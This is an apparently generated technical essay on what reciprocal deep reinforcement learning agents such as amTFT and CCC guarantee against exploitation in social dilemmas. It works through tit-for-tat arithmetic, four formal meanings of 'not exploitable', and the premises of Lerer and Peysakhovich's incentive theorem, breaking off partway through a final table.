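# What Reciprocal Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Guarantee Against Exploitation, and on What Assumptions

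## Social dilemmas and agents that cooperate conditionally

A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by defecting, although mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the example of two countries with trade barriers against each other's exports. Both would be better off if neither had barriers, yet each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When each learner in a social dilemma pursues only its own reward, they usually all defect.

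From 2017 on, researchers designed deep reinforcement learning agents (agents that use a neural network to choose their actions) that cooperate conditionally. Such an agent cooperates only while its partner's behavior, or the outcome of that behavior, passes some test. "Partner" here means the other player, even one that cheats. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich of Facebook AI Research built two of these agents. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) adds up what the partner gains by deviating from cooperation, while consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) tracks only the agent's own reward. Both are based on a strategy for a much simpler game.

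### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The standard names for the four payoffs are T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker's payoff, 0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition ensures that players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. With these numbers, turn-taking would average 2.5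 per round instead of 3.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not lead to cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because their choices there cannot affect later play. Both can foresee this, so they also defect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows which round is the last, this reasoning has no starting point, and a player's choice now can affect what the partner does later.

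How much that matters depends on how much weight future rounds carry. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes each round count δ times as much as the round before it (Axelrod writes *w*). It can represent impatience or the probability that another round takes place. A player who earns *x* in every round then has a total of *x* + δ*x* + δ²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, unbroken mutual cooperation is worth 30 to each player and unbroken mutual defection is worth 10. Some later results use the long-run average payoff per round instead of a discounted total. The averages here would be 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

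### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Axelrod's computer tournament, where it played fourteen other programs, one of them purely random, and won. Axelrod published the analysis and invited new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries. Tit-for-tat won again, although all the entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

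Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It retaliates at once, and it forgives after a single retaliation. It is also clear enough for a partner to recognize it and see that defecting brings no advantage.

The arithmetic behind that last point is short. Because tit-for-tat remembers only one round, Axelrod could show that a would-be cheat needs to consider just two plans: defect always, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. If neither beats steady cooperation, nothing does. Working the totals out from the rule with δ = 0.9, the partner of a tit-for-tat player earns

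- 30 by always cooperating (3, 3, 3, …);
- about 26.3 by alternating (5, 0, 5, 0, …);
- 14 by always defecting (5, 1, 1, 1, …).

Cooperation is the best plan here only because future payoffs carry enough weight. With these payoffs, alternation becomes better once δ falls below 2/3, and below 1/2 even constant defection beats cooperation. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only one point, however long the game goes on. It earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, for a total of 9, while a player who defected from the start would have earned 10.

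The tournament victories are weaker evidence than this calculation, because a strategy's rank depends on which other strategies are entered. Axelrod proved that no strategy is best against every partner when the future matters enough. The best reply to a constant defector is to defect, but the best reply to a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is never to defect. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and reproduced the result, but found that the original set of entries was especially favorable to tit-for-tat.

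Later designers mostly took from Axelrod his framing of the problem. Much of the theory of repeated games concerns equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Axelrod asked how one player should behave when it cannot choose its partner, and anyone who builds and releases an agent faces the same question. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) turned his answer, tit-for-tat, into a specification. They define an agent as solving a social dilemma if it has the virtues of tit-for-tat: it avoids exploitation by defectors while cooperating with cooperators, earns cooperative payoffs with other conditional cooperators, can return to cooperation after an accidental defection, is simple to explain, and gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

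They also remark that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, since the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. This is true only in a strict sense. Until somebody defects, the two strategies behave identically and both earn 30, so neither player gains by switching. They come apart after a slip. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the other can retaliate, which starts an alternating series worth 26.3 to the retaliator, or let the slip pass, which is worth 30. (These figures too follow from the rule with δ = 0.9.)

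### Games without a button marked "cooperate"

Tit-for-tat needs a labeled move to copy. Most situations have none, and to describe them researchers use Markov games, in which play goes on over many steps and the players' joint actions determine both the rewards and what happens next. A two-player Markov game consists of

- a set of states *s*, each a full description of the situation at one step;
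- a set of actions for each player, $a_1$ and $a_2$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and pair of actions;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ for each player *i*.

A policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that gives player *i* a probability for each action in each state. Once both players have a policy, the value function tells how well each can expect to do from any state:

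$$V_i(s, \pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t r_i^t\right],$$

where $r_i^t$ is player *i*'s reward *t* steps after state *s*. The Q function answers a slightly different question. It gives the expected discounted reward if a player takes some particular action *a* now and both players follow their policies from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, suppose both policies are to cooperate always. The value is 30. The Q function for cooperating now is also 30, and for defecting now and cooperating ever after it is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. The difference of 2 is what one defection gains a player whose partner does not react.

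Lerer and Peysakhovich tested their agents in two Markov games. In one, Coins, two players of different colors move up, down, left or right on a 5 × 5 board. When there is no coin on the board, one of random color appears on a random square with probability 0.1 per step. A player gets 1 point for moving onto a coin of either color, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The total score is highest when both players pick up only their own color, but each can score more by taking coins of both colors. Training games last 500 steps on average. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tested CCC on a larger, 8 × 8 board in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

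The Pong Player's Dilemma is the Atari game Pong with altered scoring. The player who scores a point gets +1 and the other gets -2. Each point therefore lowers their combined reward by 1, so they do best together by keeping the ball in play without ever scoring. The agents see only the pixels on the screen.

In Coins, a single step may lead toward a coin of the player's own color, toward the partner's coin, or toward neither, so only a run of steps shows whether the player is cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, concluded that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than single actions, and that it usually comes in degrees. In one of their games, Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game with a beam; a defecting policy fires the beam often. To check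 whether a Markov game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues play a cooperative policy and a defecting policy in every combination and put the long-run payoffs in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. The game is a social dilemma if the four payoffs satisfy the inequalities that define one. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) still uses this construction, with learning algorithms to find the policies.

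To reward a partner's cooperation with later cooperation, an agent also needs a record of what the partner did, which the current Pong screen or Coins board does not contain. A policy that receives only the current state therefore cannot maintain cooperation in either game. The designer has to add memory, either inside the neural network or as a running tally that the agent keeps.

### Training the two policies

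In self-play, two learners improve by playing against each other repeatedly. The method has produced strong players of purely competitive games. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether it would also discover something like tit-for-tat in a social dilemma, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their learners could remember the last round, started in a state where both had just cooperated, and could have learned tit-for-tat. They reliably cooperated only when the experimenters set the temptation payoff so low that the game was no longer a dilemma.

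So Lerer and Peysakhovich build the pieces separately, by running self-play twice with different rewards.

In the selfish schedule, each player receives its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. This produces the defecting policy, $\pi^D$. Selfish self-play is not guaranteed to converge in general, but when it does, the two policies form an equilibrium, up to the errors of the neural networks.

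In the cooperative schedule, each player receives the sum of both players' rewards, $R_1 + R_2$, and training produces the cooperative policy, $\pi^C$. This learning problem is easier because it amounts to a single learner controlling both players and maximizing one number, and the ordinary convergence results for reinforcement learning apply. It requires the designer to know the partner's rewards. It also equates cooperation with the highest total reward, which is natural in symmetric games like Coins but more debatable in games where a high total can come with a very unequal split.

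In Coins the selfish schedule produced players that grab every coin, and the cooperative schedule produced players that take only their own color. In Pong the selfish players compete for points while the cooperative ones hit the ball gently back and forth. Average scores in fixed-length test games between these policies were as follows:

| | Coins | Pong Player's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi^D$ against $\pi^C$ | 109 | 13 |
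| $\pi^C$ against $\pi^C$ | 68 | −1 |
| $\pi^D$ against $\pi^D$ | 2 | −7 |
| $\pi^C$ against $\pi^D$ | −56 | −26 |

The payoffs in both columns rank in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0, so each game is a prisoner's dilemma when the choice is between whole policies. The bottom row shows why nobody would want to release $\pi^C$ on its own. An agent that always played it would do well with agents that did the same, but would lose heavily to anyone who noticed and took advantage.

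### Meeting an unknown partner

A conditional cooperator has a cooperative policy, a defecting policy, and a rule for switching between them. It is trained in advance with full access to the game, then plays one game with a partner it knows nothing about. The partner might be a copy of the agent, a cooperative policy from another training run, a pure defector, or an agent designed to cheat.

Since there is only one game, the agent cannot threaten to defect in the next, as strategies in the theory of repeated games often do. It has to notice defection, respond and possibly forgive while the game is still running. Nor does it get to negotiate, or to learn over many games how this partner adapts. Everything rests on the switching rule, for which the designers make three claims:

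1. Two copies of the agent that play each other earn about as much as two players who always follow the cooperative policy.
2. Against a partner that always defects, the agent earns little less than it would have earned by defecting from the start.
3. A partner that cares only about its own payoff, and understands how the agent works, does best by cooperating.

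## Four meanings of "not exploitable"

Designers often say that an agent resists exploitation, but they mean different things by it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) calls an agent robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. This definition describes a behavior and does not specify how much the agent loses before it stops. The four meanings in this section are more exact claims about payoffs.

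Let $U_1(X, Y)$ be the total reward that an agent *X* earns over *n* rounds against a partner *Y*, and let $U_2(X, Y)$ be the partner's total. *C* and *D* stand for always cooperating and always defecting, *v* is the agent's security level per round, and *K* is a constant that does not depend on *n*.

1. The agent's shortfall is bounded. Its total never falls more than *K* below its security level: $U_1(X, Y) \ge nv - K$ for every partner *Y* and every *n*.
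2. The agent is safe against defectors. It does nearly as well against a constant defector as another defector would: $U_1(X, D) \ge U_1(D, D) - K$.
3. The agent is nearly unbeatable. No partner ever gets more than *K* ahead of it: $U_2(X, Y) - U_1(X, Y) \le K$ for every *Y* and every *n*.
4. Cheating does not pay. No partner earns more than one that always cooperates: $U_2(X, Y) \le U_2(X, C)$ for every *Y*.

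The security level, or maximin value, is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the partner does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates it for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and a partner who always defects prevents any player from averaging more than 1, so the security level is 1. In this game it equals the mutual-defection payoff, so the first two claims look more alike than they are.

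### Three simple strategies

The simplest strategies earn the following totals over 100 rounds against a constant defector. Shortfalls are measured against 100, which is the security level times the number of rounds.

| Agent | Agent's total | Partner's total | Shortfall | Partner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 104 | 1 | 5 |

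An agent that always cooperates meets none of the four definitions. If its partner cheats every round, the shortfall and the partner's lead keep growing, and the partner earns 5 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

An agent can be "not exploitable" in the first three senses without ever cooperating. One that always defects earns at least 1 in every round and never earns less than its partner. It fails the fourth sense because its partner earns more by defecting (1 per round) than by cooperating (0 per round).

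Tit-for-tat's losses to the constant defector all come in the first round. A partner that wins back tit-for-tat's cooperation and then defects again can't do more damage. Tit-for-tat earns less than its security level of 1 only in a round where it cooperates and the partner defects. It then defects until the partner cooperates, and in the round when the partner does, tit-for-tat earns 5, which is 4 above its security level. Only after that can the partner catch it cooperating again. So every loss of 1 after the first comes after a gain of 4, and in all other rounds tit-for-tat earns 1 or 3. Its running total is therefore never more than 1 below the benchmark, against any partner and at any point in the game. The partner's lead likewise never exceeds 5 points, because the partner has to give those points back before it can take them again.

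Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, and tit-for-tat's threshold of 2/3 comes from a simple trade. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in the round of the defection. In the next round it cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, so it earns 0 instead of 3. That loss counts δ times as much, so the defection pays if 2 > 3δ. Alternating between defection and cooperation repeats the same trade over and over, and has the same threshold:

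$$\frac{5}{1-\delta^2} > \frac{3}{1-\delta} \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \delta < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Constant defection earns the partner 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which beats steady cooperation only when δ is below 1/2. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, tit-for-tat deters constant defection but not alternating between defection and cooperation, so checking constant defection alone isn't enough to show that tit-for-tat deters cheating. At δ = 0.6, for example, the partner earns 7.5 by cooperating, 6.5 by always defecting and about 7.8 by alternating.

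Axelrod's proof rules out any subtler plan. The threshold is 2/3 because tit-for-tat punishes so briefly. Grim trigger, which answers a single defection by defecting forever, deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2.

Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving strategy, meets some of the four claims but not others. It defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. It follows from this rule that the strategy loses at most 2 points in each run of defections before it retaliates, and it regains at least as much as it lost when the partner next cooperates. Its shortfall therefore never exceeds 2 against any partner, and it earns 98 over 100 rounds against a constant defector. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation. Over 100 rounds, that partner earns 400, alternating between 5 and 3, while tit-for-two-tats earns 150. The strategy's shortfall is bounded and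 it is safe against constant defectors, but the alternating partner's lead grows without limit, and the partner gains by cheating at every discount factor.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

"Exploitability" has a standard meaning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Student of Games* (2021) defines it as the average amount a player loses against a best response, relative to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses every round to one who always chooses paper. A player who chooses uniformly at random breaks even on average against any opponent, so their exploitability is zero.

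*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, gives the usual formula. For each player *i*, take the gap to a best response, which is how much that player could gain by switching strategy while the other does not:

$$g_i = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Here $u_i$ is player *i*'s expected payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. The sum of the gaps is called NashConv, and exploitability is half of it. In a zero-sum game, the partner's gap measures harm to the agent because every point the partner gains comes from the agent. All equilibria of such a game also give a player the same payoff, which is that player's security level. So an agent that finds an equilibrium by playing against itself has a strategy that protects it against every opponent.

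None of this holds in general once the players' interests partly coincide, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two constant defectors have a gap of zero, so by this measure they play perfectly. When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, both average 1 per round in the long run. The defector's best response is to start cooperating, which would raise both averages to 3. The defector therefore has a large gap, 2, even though closing it would also help the supposed victim. With two constant cooperators, the gap understates the harm, because either could gain 2 per round by defecting while the other would lose 3.

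One remedy is to measure the agent's loss directly. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) does this for games with more than two players, where an equilibrium from self-play also gives no general protection against new opponents. It bounds a strategy's vulnerability, which is the payoff the strategy loses when the other players deviate. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) likewise treats vulnerability and the gap to a best response as separate quantities. MacQueen and Wright's bounds apply to games that can nearly be split into two-player games with a constant total payoff. A two-player social dilemma is far from meeting this condition, because cooperation raises the total.

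Vulnerability is also a harsh standard for a conditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat averages 3 per round with a copy of itself and 1 with a constant defector, so it loses 2 per round when a constant defector replaces the copy. No strategy could have avoided that loss, because none can earn more than 1 per round against a constant defector. The security level is a fairer benchmark because it is a payoff that some strategy can guarantee.

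### Where imitation is nearly unbeatable

The difference between two players' payoffs is always zero-sum, even when the payoffs are not, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, used this fact to find every symmetric two-player game in which no partner can get far ahead of tit-for-tat. They call tit-for-tat essentially unbeatable if no partner's total lead ever exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round, even if the partner knows the rule, plans indefinitely far ahead and never makes a mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest single-round lead is 5.

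Tit-for-tat meets this standard if and only if the game is an exact potential game. In such a game, one function of both players' actions tracks what either player gains by changing action alone. For symmetric two-player games, this is equivalent to giving each action *x* a fixed score *f*(*x*), such that a player who plays *x* against *y* finishes the round *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) ahead. In the prisoner's dilemma the score is 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Suppose the partner plays $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, and tit-for-tat starts with $y_0$ and then copies. The partner's total lead is

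$$[f(x_0) - f(y_0)] + [f(x_1) - f(x_0)] + \dots + [f(x_T) - f(x_{T-1})] = f(x_T) - f(y_0).$$

Everything in between cancels, leaving only the lead from one round. Every symmetric game with two actions per player has such scores. So do many standard economic models with more actions, including public goods games and competition between two firms that choose how much to produce.

With three actions the cancellation can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, a partner who knows that tit-for-tat will copy its last move can beat that move every time. Duersch and colleagues also construct a less obvious game, with actions A, B and C, in which a partner that cycles from A to B to C and back loses 1 point to tit-for-tat, then gains 10, then loses 1, so its lead grows by 8 every three rounds. An imitator that copies the partner's action only when the partner has just earned more does not keep falling behind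 in that game. Once it plays C, the partner cannot earn more than it does, so it keeps playing C.

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) had already studied the pickier rule. It was prompted by an experiment in which people played a market game against learning algorithms and easily beat all of them except the one that imitated. The paper proves that a partner can get ahead of this imitator without limit if and only if the payoff differences contain a rock-paper-scissors pattern, meaning a set of actions in which every action loses to some other action in the set. Without that pattern, the partner's lead is limited, but the limit may be more than one round's worth. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2022) extends the rule to a class of games with any number of players, including the public goods game.

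A nearly unbeatable strategy can still earn a low payoff. Duersch and colleagues use the game of chicken as an example. Two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Swerving guarantees at least 1, which is the security level. Suppose tit-for-tat starts by swerving and meets a partner that always drives straight. It earns 1 in the first round, then copies its partner and gets 0 in every later round. Over 100 rounds it earns 1, when it could have earned 100 by always swerving. Its partner earns 4, so tit-for-tat trails by only 3, as the theorem guarantees. It also earns slightly more than a constant defector, here a driver who never swerves, would have. Only the first of the four claims fails, and the shortfall grows with each round after the first.

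This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives the lowest combined payoff of any pair of moves, 2 points per round. An agent that stays nearly level with its partner must therefore average close to 1 point per round or better.

The imitation theorems also assume that the players repeat a simultaneous-move game and that the agent can copy its partner's last action. Neither assumption holds in Coins or Pong. Treating two whole policies as the actions does not fix this, because a partner can follow a third policy or switch partway through. Any guarantee for an agent in these games therefore needs a separate proof.

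### SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC

Lerer and Peysakhovich evaluate their agents with three scores, each an average over many games of fixed length:

$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = U_1(X, X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X) = U_1(X, D) - U_1(D, D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X) = U_2(X, C) - U_2(X, D)$$

SelfMatch is what an agent earns with a copy of itself. It measures cooperation and corresponds to none of the four meanings. Safety measures the second meaning by comparing how well the agent does against a defector with how well a defector would do. IncentC measures part of the fourth by subtracting the partner's reward for always defecting from its reward for always cooperating. No metric in the set measures the bounded shortfall or the partner's lead.

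In the prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds, without discounting, the definitions give these scores:

| Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | −100 | −200 |
| Always defect | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | −1 | 196 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 300 | −2 | 192 |

The last two strategies are almost equally good by these scores, but the partner that defects every other round earns 400 against tit-for-two-tats, 100 more than it could get by cooperating. A positive IncentC means only that a partner earns less by always defecting than by cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich report a positive IncentC for amTFT, and they also trained a partner against amTFT to look for other ways of cheating.

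### Against whom, for how long, and how reliably

The choice of partners matters most when some of them are spiteful. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma had a third option, to burn the payoffs, which left both players with −1 whatever the other did. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium and give each player 1. The security level would drop to −1, because a partner could burn the payoffs every round, even though this would also lower its own payoff. An agent could then be safe against defectors and still earn −1 per round against a burner. Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that CCC secures at least the mutual-defection payoff in the long run against a partner that learns to serve its own interests, but say that it has no general guarantee against one that sets out to destroy value.

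The length of the game can also change whether a strategy counts as exploitable. If tit-for-tat's partner knows that there will be exactly 100 rounds, it can defect in the last one without fear of retaliation and earn 302 instead of 300. In an endless game, small losses can recur. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a defector could exploit amTFT infinitely many times, since amTFT returns to cooperation after each punishment phase whether or not the partner has stopped defecting. Tit-for-tat avoids this by waiting for the partner to cooperate first.

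Ueda counts a strategy as unbeatable if its long-run average payoff per round is at least as high as every other player's. A one-time loss, whether of 5 points or 5 million, does not change a long-run average, so it does not count under this definition. Duersch and colleagues use running totals because they want to count losses even when only a finite number of rounds are lost.

Finally, a guarantee may hold in every game or only on average. Tit-for-tat's maximum loss of 1 holds in every game, provided it sees its partner's moves correctly and carries out its own. The random rock-paper-scissors player, which Ueda's definition also counts as unbeatable, breaks even only on average and can fall far behind in an unlucky run. In games with random rewards, luck can also mislead the agent about its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the Pong Player's Dilemma so that conceding a point gave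 a reward of −20 with probability 0.1, instead of −2 every time, which left the expected reward unchanged. But CCC judges its partner by the rewards it has received, and in games of 1,000 steps its Safety fell from −4.6 to −12.2. Its IncentC fell from 3.3 to −5.7, so a partner that always defected now earned more than one that always cooperated.

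## The incentive theorem of approximate Markov tit-for-tat

IncentC tests only constant defection, but a partner could try to cheat in many other ways, too many to test in Coins or Pong. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore prove that, under certain conditions, no partner strategy can earn more against amTFT than cooperating would.

Game theorists already knew that some punishment can achieve this when players are patient enough. Garrido-Merchán applies Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 theorem to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If δ is close enough to 1, any attainable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1 can be sustained in some equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't specify how to punish in a game where the state keeps changing and no action is labeled "defect". amTFT works this out by estimating how much the partner gained from an action, and then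 how long both players must defect to wipe out the gain.

### Debit and punishment length

amTFT starts out following the cooperative policy. At each step it compares the partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen for the partner. The comparison uses $Q_2^{CC}(s, a)$, the partner's Q function when both players follow their cooperative policies. The debit of an action $a_2$ is

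$$d(s, a_2) = Q_2^{CC}(s, a_2) - Q_2^{CC}(s, \pi_2^C(s)).$$

A positive debit means the action would earn the partner more than cooperating if the agent did not react. amTFT counts any such action as a defection. It does not count an action that departs from the cooperative policy but gains the partner nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, the two Q values for the partner are 32 and 30, so the debit of defecting is 2. The debit is the same for every discount factor, because the two Q values differ only in the current round, where the partner gets 5 instead of 3.

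The agent needs the partner's reward function to compute a debit. Newer work tries to remove this requirement. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) lists Lerer and Peysakhovich's method among the most closely related work, but examines how an agent that learns only from its own reward could sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and lead a defecting partner to cooperate.

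After a defection, amTFT plays the defecting policy for *k* steps and then goes back to the cooperative policy. Write $D_kC$ for this sequence, and *s′* for the state that follows the defection. The agent picks the smallest *k* for which

$$V_2(s', \pi^C, \pi^C) - V_2(s', D_kC, D_kC) > \alpha d.$$

The left side is the partner's loss when both players defect for *k* steps before resuming cooperation, compared with cooperating throughout. The multiplier α, which the designer sets above 1, makes this loss larger than the gain. The paper prints the two values on the left in the opposite order, which makes the left side negative. Because the right side is positive, no punishment would be long enough to satisfy the inequality as printed.

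In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of mutual defection gives the partner 1 instead of 3. A punishment of *k* rounds therefore costs it

$$2(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{k-1}) = \frac{2(1 - \delta^k)}{1 - \delta}.$$

With δ = 0.9 and α = 1.5, this loss must exceed 3. It is 2 after one round and 3.8 after two, so *k* is 2.

One round of punishment is enough for tit-for-tat because its partner gives up 3 points in that round to win back cooperation. A partner of amTFT can defect during the punishment phase, so it loses only 2 points per round. One round can't deter it, because the loss of 2 comes a step later than the gain of 2 and is therefore discounted. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62.

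### The theorem and its premises

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a partner that knows how the agent works and cares only about its own discounted reward. It rests on five premises:

- The cooperative policies are exchangeable. If two pairs of policies both maximize the players' total reward, then each player can swap its policy for the one from the other pair without changing what either of them earns.
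- The game is $\pi^D$-dominant. When the agent is about to defect for *k* steps and both players will cooperate afterward, the partner can do no better during those *k* steps than to follow its own defecting policy. This must hold in every state and for every *k*.
- The agent has exact policies and exact Q functions.
- There is no noise. The agent sees what the partner does, and neither player acts by mistake.
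- The partner has enough to lose. If $d^*$ is the largest debit of any action in any state, then from every state *s*

$$V_2(s, \pi^C, \pi^C) - V_2(s, \pi^D, \pi^D) > \frac{d^*}{\delta}.$$

If all five hold, the partner earns the most by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and defecting whenever the agent punishes. Two players who start out cooperating therefore cooperate forever. If they start in a punishment phase, they return to cooperation when it ends.

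For the prisoner's dilemma, the last premise becomes 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, which holds when δ is above 1/2. This is also the threshold for grim trigger, which Garrido-Merchán writes as (T − R)/(T − P). The thresholds are the same because the premise compares the gain from one defection with the loss from a permanent end to cooperation, and grim trigger punishes a defection by defecting permanently.

The scores of whole policies give a rough idea of whether Coins and Pong meet the same condition. Stealing a coin gains a player 1 point, while a complete breakdown of cooperation lowers its score from 68 to 2. In Pong, scoring gains 1 point and a breakdown costs 6. At the start of a game, then, there seems to be plenty to lose in Coins and somewhat less in Pong. Near the end of a game of known length there is almost nothing to lose, and the condition fails. (This comparison ignores discounting and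 uses average scores, so it is no substitute for checking every state.)

#### When cooperative policies are not exchangeable

Suppose two players each choose B or S, and both get 1 point if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Always choosing B and always choosing S are both perfectly cooperative strategies, but they are incompatible. If an amTFT agent that learned to play B meets a partner that learned to play S, the partner's debit by amTFT's definition is −1, since it would have earned a point by choosing B. The agent therefore detects no defection and keeps playing B, and both get 0 in every round.

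A related failure occurs when designers disagree about what counts as cooperation. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained one variant of amTFT to maximize the total reward and another to also give weight to equality. In one of their games, the payoffs are 4 and 1 if both players choose B, 2 and 2 if both choose S, and zero for each if their choices differ, so B gives a higher total but a less equal split than S. Agents with different goals did much worse together than agents with the same goal, and amTFT did not classify the mismatch as defection.

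In a version of Coins with a similar conflict, the agent made the opposite error by classifying some of its partner's moves as defection and punishing them, although the partner's goal treated both players impartially. Agents from separate training runs usually did cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins, where there is one obvious way to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues also built a more flexible amTFT, which first checks whether its partner is merely following a different welfare standard and, if so, picks again from a list of standards. Cooperation improved whenever the two players' lists overlapped, but an agent that accepts either standard ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

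#### When defecting is not the best reply to punishment

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, $\pi^D$-dominance is easy to check. During a punishment phase, the agent defects whatever the partner does, so the partner gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The partner's choice has no effect on later rounds.

In a Markov game, the partner's actions during punishment also determine the state in which cooperation resumes. Cooperation never resumes in selfish training, so $\pi^D$ doesn't learn to account for this. A partner that planned ahead might use the punishment phase to reach a state that benefits it once cooperation resumes, and the punishment would then reduce its payoff by less than the agent calculated.

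As a constructed example, suppose that while the agent is defecting, the partner can give up its 1 point in a round to collect 4 extra points when cooperation resumes. The agent expects two rounds of punishment to reduce the partner's payoff by 3.8. But the partner defects in the first round and gives up its point in the second, so it loses only 2 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 4 = 1.46. It now gains overall by defecting, even though the agent's calculation followed the rule exactly.

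### Why one deviation is enough to check

Once the designer has fixed the agent's rule, the partner faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, whose state combines the game state and the number of punishment steps left. Garrido-Merchán similarly notes that standard single-agent methods can find the best response to any opponent that follows a fixed rule with finitely many internal states. This reduction fails if the opponent is also learning.

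A standard shortcut for such problems is that, with discounting and bounded rewards, a plan is optimal if the partner cannot gain by departing from it at any single step and then returning to it. If the partner departs several times, removing the last departure doesn't lower its payoff, because from that point on it is the only departure. The same reasoning then applies to the one before it, and so on until none remain. If the departures never stop, cutting off those far enough in the future changes the total payoff by an arbitrarily small amount, because later rewards are discounted more heavily.

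Lerer and Peysakhovich apply this to the two situations in which the partner can find itself.

Suppose the agent is cooperating and the partner takes an action with a positive debit *d*. Without any reaction it would gain *d*. The punishment starts one step later, in state *s′*, so the partner's loss counts δ times as much. By the choice of *k*, the loss at *s′* is greater than α*d*. The net change in the partner's payoff is therefore less than

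$$d - \delta \alpha d = (1 - \alpha\delta)\, d,$$

which is zero or negative if α is at least 1/δ. An action whose debit is zero or negative brings no punishment, but no gain either.

It remains to show that a suitable *k* exists. As *k* grows, the loss approaches that of permanent mutual defection, which by the last premise exceeds $d^*/\delta$ and so exceeds $d/\delta$. With α = 1/δ, some finite punishment is therefore always long enough.

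Now suppose the agent is in a punishment phase. The partner cannot change the phase's length, and by $\pi^D$-dominance it can do no better than to defect until the phase ends, which completes the proof.

With δ = 0.9 and *k* = 2, the partner's decision problem in the prisoner's dilemma has just three states. The table gives its discounted total for each choice, assuming that it chooses well afterward:

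| Agent's situation | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | 30 | 28.58 |
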